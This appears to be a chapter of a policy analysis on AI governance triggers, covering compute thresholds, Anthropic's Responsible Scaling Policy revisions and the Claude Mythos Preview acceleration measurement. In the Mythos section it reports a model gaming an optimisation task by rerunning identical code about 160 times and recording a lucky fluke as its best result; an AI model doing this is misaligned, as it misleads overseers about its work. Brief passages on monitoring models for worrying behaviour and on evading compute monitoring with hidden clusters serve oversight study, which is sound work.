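A few proposals do use compute limits to stop development. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is a hundredth of California's threshold, and training Llama 3.1 took 38 times as much compute as the ceiling would allow.

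The coalition would enforce the ceiling by controlling where chips are kept. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so 16 running at half speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations. They would pass 10^22 in about two weeks, so a small hidden cluster could evade the monitoring rule far more easily than the ban.

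Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. They set the limit low because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. It falls just below the training compute of some well-known 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could go on using those models. The low limit also allows for better training methods, since a model trained with 10^24 operations when the treaty takes effect would be more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

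Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a clearer warning, because researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and a ban on training comes too late once a dangerous model exists. Governments would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be much more intrusive, and more chips would have spread to more places. This is a strong argument for acting before training, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 10^24 rather than some other number. The halt would also have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues expect it might last decades, and accept that it would forgo useful AI and give up the American lead.

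Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the agreement has conditions for ending. They might include a field of alignment research with a record of success over several years, a consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

Other drafts set different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a proposal by Trager and others at 10^24 and one by the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, proposes that governments meet at least once a year to review the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends using compute as the condition for a pause, arguing that tests of a model's abilities cannot cover every risk. Other proposals would limit how companies divide their compute between research and customers.

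### Effective compute and the rule of re-testing

The compute rules closest to a rate trigger came from AI companies' early safety policies. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required new tests for dangerous capabilities whenever "effective compute" had grown fourfold. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, used a factor of two, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for a factor of six.

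Effective compute is the number of operations used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, a run of 10^25 operations using it counts as 2 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler report that the compute in notable training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. Multiplying these rates gives growth in effective compute of about twelvefold a year.

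If g is the yearly growth factor and k is the multiple that triggers new tests, the time between tests is 12 × log k / log g months. With g at 12, a company would have to test about every 3.3 months if k is two, every 6.7 months if k is four, and every 8.7 months if k is six. If improvements in method sped up from threefold to ninefold a year, g would rise to 36 and the interval for a k of four would shrink to 4.6 months. Tests therefore become more frequent as growth speeds up, without anyone having to decide how fast is too fast. In the earlier illustration's terms, a re-testing rule fixes M, the tolerated growth per safety cycle, and lets the length of the cycle vary.

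However, the rule requires only a test. It would limit speed only if the company also had to wait for the results before scaling up further. If each fourfold increase in effective compute required a three-month test, effective compute could then double no faster than every month and a half.

The larger difficulty is that a developer has to estimate how much computation its new methods save, and those methods are trade secrets. Outsiders can count chips, but they cannot check that estimate without the company's help. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure, which makes it a poor basis for a law.

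### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She found no policy that justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller number. No model in use then exceeded the American threshold of 10^26, so that threshold rested on a guess about future models. Cohere had a commercial interest in the question and based its own policy paper, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on Hooker's essay, but she is correct that the policies didn't justify their numbers.

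Hooker also doubts that anyone could supply a justification. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts the next piece of text. These laws are much less useful for predicting when a particular ability will appear. Skill at writing code has improved fairly predictably with scale, but many other abilities have improved erratically. Many of the laws are also based on fewer than 100 models.

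The 2023 order shows how a compute limit can go wrong. It set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded this threshold by a factor of six, but Hooker saw no sign that such models were clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

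Another part of Hooker's case is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count, while the laws' limits are in operations. Hooker points out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. But Meta trained Llama on far more text. By the rule of thumb, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon, on 3.5 trillion tokens, and about 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, on 15 trillion. Llama was 22 times smaller but used only about five times less computation. The two models were released less than a year apart, so that saving is still large enough to be a problem for anyone who wants to set a permanent limit.

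### How far a fixed line drifts

If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the American order appeared in October 2023 would have taken about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later, 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. By the end of 2026, a developer could build a model that capable while staying below the European threshold of 10^25. At this rate, the computation needed to match a model that just reaches a fixed threshold falls tenfold about every two years and one month.

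The threefold yearly gain is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Their proposed treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because otherwise the smallest cluster inspectors had to monitor would shrink to a third of its size each year, until even home computers became dangerous.

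Drift is a reason to lower the threshold, but the falling cost of compute is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler note that the computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually applies to smaller developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. A threshold can therefore miss dangerous models while regulators struggle with a growing number of ordinary ones above it.

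Compute thresholds have to be updated over time, and some laws make this easier than others. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation. An earlier draft of California's law let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covers, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

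Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one, covering the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several measures of risk. This would keep an inspector's workload steady. It would be a bad trigger for slowing down, because the same share of models would exceed it whether all models were harmless or all were dangerous. Developers also could not be sure before training whether their model would exceed it.

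### Gaining capability without crossing the line

Developers can also get more from a model without a larger training run. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces examples from which a smaller "student" learns. Fenwick describes how a student nearly as capable as its teacher could stay under 10^25. This matters a lot for controlling who has access to a dangerous ability, but less for noticing the ability when it first appears, because someone normally has to train the teacher first, and the teacher may well be above that threshold.

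Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards, poses a more direct problem. In 2024 Heim and Koessler left it out of their count of training compute because it used so little. Combined with longer reasoning at run time, it has since produced the reasoning models, and Epoch AI's index has risen more than twice as fast since they appeared. A count of pre-training alone would have left out training that helped cause the clearest acceleration on record. California's law counts reinforcement learning, which now looks wise, and also counts "other material modifications" to an earlier model.

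Neither legal threshold counts the computation a model uses at run time, when it answers questions or carries out tasks. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the upper end, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that run-time computation could stop training-compute thresholds from working at all. Adding it to the total would not solve the problem, the paper explains, because the same model would fall above or below the threshold depending on how someone used it. However, a model at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in run-time computation.

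### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but none of these links is exact. They therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models worth testing. The tests would then determine what safeguards those models need. The EU already regulates large websites this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess its risks, even though the danger doesn't begin at exactly that number.

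They also propose, as a general principle, that a crude measure should lead only to light and reversible requirements. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies much the same reasoning to registration. If a harmless model exceeds the compute threshold, its developer only has to fill in some forms, and the government learns who is building the largest systems. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects compute as a basis for high-stakes decisions.

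This answers Hooker's charge of arbitrariness in the case of reporting laws. Their threshold only has to catch the leading models, and Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. The threshold does have to change as methods improve, and the laws need a second way to cover models that become dangerous below it, both of which the EU provides for.

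The same principle counts against the treaty ceiling, which ties the most burdensome response to the crudest measure. Scher and colleagues could reply that compute is the only measure available before a model exists, and that missing one warning might leave no chance to act on another. Whether that reply is sufficient depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and counting operations can't establish that likelihood.

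None of these laws addresses how fast training compute grows, although Paul Christiano suggested a direct limit on the growth of effective training compute in 2023. A developer that trained a model with 10^26 operations one year and 10^28 the next would have the same duties in California both times. California also does not require developers to publish how much compute they used, so its residents could not work out the growth rate from the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and lists recursive self-improvement among the problems that the state still has to address.

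## Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress

The compute laws don't account for how fast AI is improving, but at least one company's safety policy does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold that is met when automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has rewritten the definition several times and has also changed what it promises to do in response. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, a judgment based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

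| Version | Date | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | None; the nearest equivalent concerned models that could replicate themselves |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | One threshold for models that greatly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two thresholds: automating a junior researcher's work, and "dramatic acceleration" |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | One threshold: two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year |
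| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | The same, clarified to mean progress in overall AI capability |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Twice the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI, with further acceleration likely |

Versions 2.2, 3.2 and 3.3 left this threshold alone.

### "Dramatic acceleration" in numbers

In 2024 Anthropic decided that early signs of self-replication did not require stronger safeguards, and it added the threshold for automated research. It warned of "rapid, unpredictable advances in AI" that might outpace the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks.

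Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was a level trigger, which a model would reach if it could do the whole job of a fully remote junior researcher at Anthropic. The higher one, AI R&D-5, was a rate trigger, "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which meant faster growth in effective compute. It would be met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

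Anthropic showed how it had worked out the average. Training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year. Better training methods were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements made after training another 3-fold:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years at that rate multiply effective compute by 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The first two factors came from Epoch AI's research, but the third was an informal estimate, and squaring the total magnifies any error in that estimate. If improvements after training were worth only 2-fold a year, the baseline would fall to about 24 and the threshold to about 550.

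Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped these figures and the lower threshold, AI R&D-4. It set a single threshold, the point at which AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one year. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

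### Twice the progress or twice the productivity

Readers soon pointed out that the new sentence could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI systems become more capable or that it doubles the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic confirmed that it meant the first. It presented this as a minor clarification, although in the change log for version 3.1 it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition.

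Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double the speed at which training methods improve, because researchers also need computing power. Suppose a typical improvement takes five weeks of thinking and programming and five weeks of waiting for experiments to run. If AI doubles the researchers' productivity, their part takes two and a half weeks and the whole project takes seven and a half weeks instead of ten, so methods improve a third faster. Even if the researchers' part took no time, the experiments would still take five weeks, and methods would improve only twice as fast as they did originally.

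Better methods are also only part of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which training compute triples each year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, or 81-fold growth. If compute still triples, methods have to improve 27-fold that year, which would take three years at the old pace.

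Putting the two examples together gives the following.

| Effect of AI on the researchers' part of the work | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly gain including compute | Overall speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 3-fold | 9-fold | 1 |
| Twice as productive | 4.3-fold | 13-fold | 1.17 |
| Takes no time | 9-fold | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's threshold | 27-fold | 81-fold | 2 |

On these assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only 17%, and even researchers who worked instantaneously would not reach the threshold. Real companies could speed up progress more than this, because AI can also help them choose better experiments or run them on fewer chips. But the example explains why Cotra's rough estimate of the extra research labour needed to double the pace was ten times the original amount rather than twice. Under the reading Anthropic chose, the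 threshold would be reached far later than under the other reading.

Reading the threshold as a doubling of overall progress is better for a trigger based on response time, since testers and governments have to keep up with the models, not with the output of Anthropic's staff. But this reading gives less warning, because research inside the company changes greatly before overall progress doubles. Anthropic wrote in both version 3.0 and version 3.4 that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses, but neither version contains one.

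### The baseline and the factor of two

Version 3.4 offers two ways to meet the threshold. The first, a level trigger, requires Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The second is the doubling, which now has several conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. As in 2025, Anthropic counts a doubling that it expects, even if the doubling has not yet appeared in its data.

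The double comparison settles a case raised in discussion. Suppose that chips become scarce and progress without AI's help would slow from 9-fold a year to 3-fold, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate of progress, since 9 is 3 squared, yet the models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress might well continue at the same pace. That is reasonable, since people outside the company have as much time to respond as they did before. However, the company can become heavily dependent on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold, and progress could then jump if chips became plentiful again.

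Anthropic's definition no longer mentions the years 2018 to 2024, and removing them may have raised the threshold considerably. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, double the pace from before reasoning models is 12 points a year, which the world has exceeded since late 2024. Double the faster pace since then is 28 points a year. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in August 2026 that factors other than AI had caused Anthropic's speed-up in 2025. If so, the faster pace could become part of the baseline. Anthropic does not define its threshold on Epoch AI's scale, but the same problem with the baseline arises on any measure where progress sped up before AI was doing much of the research.

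There is still a good argument for changing the baseline. Reasoning models showed that human researchers can speed up progress with a new idea, and a trigger meant to detect automation should not go off whenever they have one. But the cause of the acceleration doesn't matter to someone who has to prepare for the next model. If Anthropic doubled its pace only by buying more chips, its safety team would have as little time as if automation had caused the doubling, but the threshold would not apply.

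Anthropic explains in detail what counts as a doubling but not why it chose a factor of two over one and a half or three. Its stated reasons concern automated research in general: AI is probably better suited to AI research than to other sciences, progress there is easier to assess, and faster AI progress could make every other danger arrive sooner. In July 2026 it added that the threshold was meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and had "proven difficult to operationalize". A doubled pace is not a natural boundary for that onset because, as Davidson's three stages show, progress could become self-reinforcing well before its pace had doubled, and the pace could also double once and then level off.

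One could defend the factor more modestly as a limit on how much changes between safety checks. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers from its models, every three to six months. At the 9-fold yearly pace in its example, effective compute triples in six months. Doubling that pace would make it grow 9-fold in six months, so each report would have to cover as much progress as a whole year did before. Researchers could study whether Anthropic's safeguards would be adequate for a tripling between reports but not for a 9-fold increase, and the answer would give the company a better reason for its number than it has offered so far.

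### What follows when Anthropic reaches the threshold

The 2025 policy tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are graded sets of safeguards. For a model that reached AI R&D-5, Anthropic required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which would stop even hostile states from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic also expected to need an "affirmative case", a written argument identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and showing that the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

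The detailed rules for missing safeguards dealt with ASL-3, the level below. If Anthropic could not implement the required safeguards, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. In the meantime, it would not train any model that was equally or more capable: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic had yet to write equivalent rules for ASL-4, but its general promise also covered that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophes without adequate safeguards.

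Since version 3.0, Anthropic has instead linked the threshold to a programme of safety work. It plans to complete unconventional "moonshot" research on security against the world's best-funded attackers. It also plans to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models. It will test its models' alignment systematically and build an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined. The Risk Reports will describe the results, and at least one outside expert will review them.

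Much of this work does not depend on the threshold. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, sets calendar dates for many of the same projects. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says Anthropic completed the bug-finding goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months before the deadline and before it announced that it had met the threshold. The automated system it built competed against bug bounties that had run from April to September on its safeguards for biological weapons. Anthropic would presumably have made this progress however fast AI was improving.

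Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It believes that at this threshold every frontier developer should make a strong argument that its models will not help anyone cause a catastrophe. The argument would have to cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and attackers backed by powerful states. It would also have to show that the models had not acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

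The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then hold back development as needed until it can make the strong argument or loses its lead. The second is when all competitors at that level can show that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

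In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that these two cases leave out the most likely one, in which a strong competitor is close behind and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although it wrote in version 3.4 that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances as well. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" after announcing in November that it had met the threshold.

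Mowshowitz also objects that none of the planned measures addresses the central danger of automated research, that capabilities might grow too quickly for anyone to control. He is largely right. Better monitoring and faster testing help Anthropic keep up with its own models, but they do not delay the next one or give anyone outside the company more time.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

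Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued in version 3.0 that the danger to the world depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

Uncertain measurement was another reason. Karnofsky, who helped invent these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He pointed to the company's experience assessing biological weapons risk. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that pauses when the evidence is this unclear cannot convince others to pause too. The strict rules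 also gave staff a motive to argue that models were below a threshold, because admitting otherwise could be ruinously expensive.

Karnofsky thought the next threshold would expose this problem. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching AI R&D-5 or its biological equivalent within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from hostile states by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's business so severely that the effect would be much the same.

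In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the policy but came to approve of it cautiously. They agreed that competition was a real obstacle and had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not follow. They also welcomed the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

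They still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends going ahead would not have the same effect. Other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken them too. Williams and Freund added that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They also said it could have made further promises without giving up much, such as requiring its board to approve more capable models.

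The old promise had always contained an exception. Williams and Freund trace it to the first policy, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund describe the rewrite as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong precautions and could relax them if its rivals did not match them, whereas now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

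Mowshowitz was much harsher. He accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Outsiders had understood the safety levels as a way to bind the company, so that it would either keep its word when that became expensive or have to admit that it had not. Now Anthropic had to make a strong argument, and would itself judge whether the argument was strong. He feared that a company with no obligation to pause would also stop maintaining the ability to do so.

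Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause by one company had never been a central goal. He had wanted the policies to push companies into building safeguards, to test rules that governments might later adopt, and to create agreement about the risks. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and he was surprised at how few people could say exactly who had promised them what. But he regretted that the first version had given too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment.

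The texts support Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic made a promise. "We will pause training" is a commitment rather than an aspiration, and the exception applied only if a competitor was at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not invoke the exception, and wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, of stopping while less careful rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky had considered keeping the promise until the exception was needed but decided against it, partly because the old rules were already distorting the company's safety work. He has also said that he began pressing for the rewrite in February 2025, a month before Anthropic published version 2.1, which still contained the pause rule. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so the change broke no rule, but people who treated the pause as settled had good reason to feel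 misled.

Karnofsky's case is stronger on the separate question of whether the promise was wise. He expected a lone pause in the political climate of early 2026 to make Anthropic look deluded while helping its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He did not rule out a lone pause for good, but he thought the right moment would depend on the politics of the time and on what evidence could persuade other people. He had very little confidence that anyone could write such conditions down in advance. He said he had described, in a private document, the kinds of circumstances that would call for a pause, and that he might publish a version later.

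## Claude Mythos Preview: measuring an acceleration

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, contains the first public attempt to test a rate trigger on a real model. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) Anthropic found that its models had begun to improve faster, by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, but concluded that it had not crossed its threshold of doubled progress. Both findings can be true because the threshold also requires that AI caused the acceleration. Seven months later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

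Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive work on software security, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction.

### From benchmark scores to a slope ratio

Until 2026, Anthropic relied heavily on a set of automated research tasks, such as making a small language model train faster. A model that failed them was unlikely to speed up AI research by much. Mythos Preview beat the human benchmarks on almost all of them, so Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to rule out a large speedup. It turned instead to the trend in its models' overall capability, which it calculated in four steps.

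1. Anthropic puts all models on one scale. It uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the Anthropic ECI or AECI, which covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly the company's own.
2. It takes the highest score each Claude model achieved under any setting, and drops every model that did not beat its predecessors.
3. It chooses a breakpoint, a date when the trend might have changed, and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it.
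4. It divides the later slope by the earlier one to get the slope ratio.

Anthropic did this with three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The table gives the lowest and highest results, with slopes in AECI points per year.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

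The earlier slope hardly depends on the breakpoint, but the later one more than doubles when the breakpoint moves by one model. Anthropic had no rule for choosing the breakpoint. It introduced the slope ratio in the same document in which it applied the ratio to Mythos Preview, and it did not say what ratio would count as crossing the threshold. The range of possible ratios includes a doubling, so the measurement could not establish or rule out that the rate of progress had doubled.

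The choice of benchmarks worried Anthropic more than the choice of breakpoint. Few existing tests are hard enough for Mythos Preview, which makes its score imprecise, and another equally reasonable selection could have favoured the model's strengths or its weaknesses. Anthropic repeated the calculation without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models. The bend remained, but its size varied significantly.

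### Why one model makes the ratio fragile

Simple arithmetic shows where a ratio as high as 4.3 comes from. Nine days after the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.7. It put the slope up to Opus 4.6 at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line. (The slope differs from the 15.7 in the table because Anthropic recalculates the whole index when it adds models.) At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points take 0.43 years, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend.

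Opus 4.6 had come out two months before Mythos Preview. On the old trend, Anthropic would have expected a gain of 2.3 points in that time. Adding the 5.8 extra points gives 8.1 points in two months, or 48 a year, which is about 3.6 times the old slope. The general formula is:

slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of the old trend) / (months since the breakpoint)

Here that is 1 + 5.1/2, or about 3.6. Anthropic's highest figure, 4.3, differs because it came from the earlier version of the index and because the illustration assumes Opus 4.6 sat exactly on the old line.

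Because the denominator is only two months, small changes have a large effect on the ratio. If Anthropic had finished the same model but announced it in June, it would have been 3.1 months ahead of the trend four months after the breakpoint, for a ratio of 1.8. Announcing the same model two months later would therefore have moved the result from well above a doubling to just below it.

The score affects the ratio similarly. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 158.91 points, with a 95% interval from 156.19 to 162.84. Moving the score to either end of that interval gives ratios from 2.4 to 5.3. This range is too narrow, because the interval reflects only which of Anthropic's benchmarks enter the calculation and leaves out the uncertainty in the score for Opus 4.6.

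We also can't tell a one-time jump from a lasting increase in speed using a single new model. The next table compares the two, with the later line running straight from the breakpoint to the newest model.

| Months since the breakpoint | Ratio after a one-time jump of 5.8 points | Ratio after a lasting doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 2 |

For the first few months, the one-time jump looks more alarming than a real doubling of the pace, which would add only about one point a month to the old trend. It would take roughly three months for a model's score to exceed the old trend by more than its margin of error, and longer for other models to confirm the new pace. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

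### Deciding what caused the jump

Anthropic uses the slope ratio to rule out acceleration caused by AI. If overall progress has not sped up, AI is unlikely to have doubled it. If progress has sped up, the company has to find out why.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers responsible, who confirmed that they had made the important advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic conceded that this evidence was also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal its research. It gave outside reviewers more information than it published.

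Anthropic also argued that the slope is backward-looking, because any speedup in the work on Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, and nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagrees with this inference in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He points out that if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce an even larger one. Greenblatt is right, and the timing argument is reassuring only if the interviews are correct.

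In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic employees reported several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. In other cases, nobody could cleanly divide the credit after reviewing the project's full history.

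The final decision rested mostly on daily use of the model. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer talked with employees, watched their work, and judged that the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones. In one of the failures Anthropic published, the model was asked to speed up a piece of code. It ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one such fluke as a new best. Of 18 employees surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

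A less comforting result came from an outside partner, which gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five main insights. Mythos Preview found four, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to match Mythos Preview's result. The problem was unusually well suited to AI because it had a clear goal and quick feedback, but the testers had also given the model very little time. Anthropic said it held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

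### Attribution as a second condition

Outsiders can imitate the slope calculation using public benchmark scores, although their result will differ from Anthropic's, but they cannot repeat the interviews. Only Anthropic, or someone it admits, can therefore check the condition it added, that AI caused the acceleration. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since finding that AI rather than human ingenuity was responsible would create additional obligations.

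An earlier case shows how outside review can help with this. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which drew on some unpublished material, found that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and did not support its conclusion. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The reviewers still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons not in Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

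METR's review could correct weak reasoning only because Anthropic chose to cooperate. It also concerned whether Opus 4.6 could do researchers' jobs, which outsiders can test directly, whereas they have less to test when the claim is about who thought of an idea.

As researchers use AI for more of their work, it becomes harder to tell how much it speeds up progress. Interviews can establish that a team had little help from AI, but only while such teams exist. By September 2026 Anthropic regarded its use of recent models as "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". Measuring AI's contribution to that progress would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have moved without it. The strongest evidence would come from an experiment in which Anthropic withheld AI from randomly chosen projects, but a company competing with several others has little reason to run one.

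In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the jump mainly to the size of Mythos Preview, which is larger than the Opus models, an explanation that requires neither a research breakthrough nor automation. Moving to a larger size of model gives a company a one-time gain, after which its pace returns to normal. If Mowshowitz is right, the threshold was still not crossed, but Anthropic learned only part of the cause from its interviews.

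### From productivity to progress

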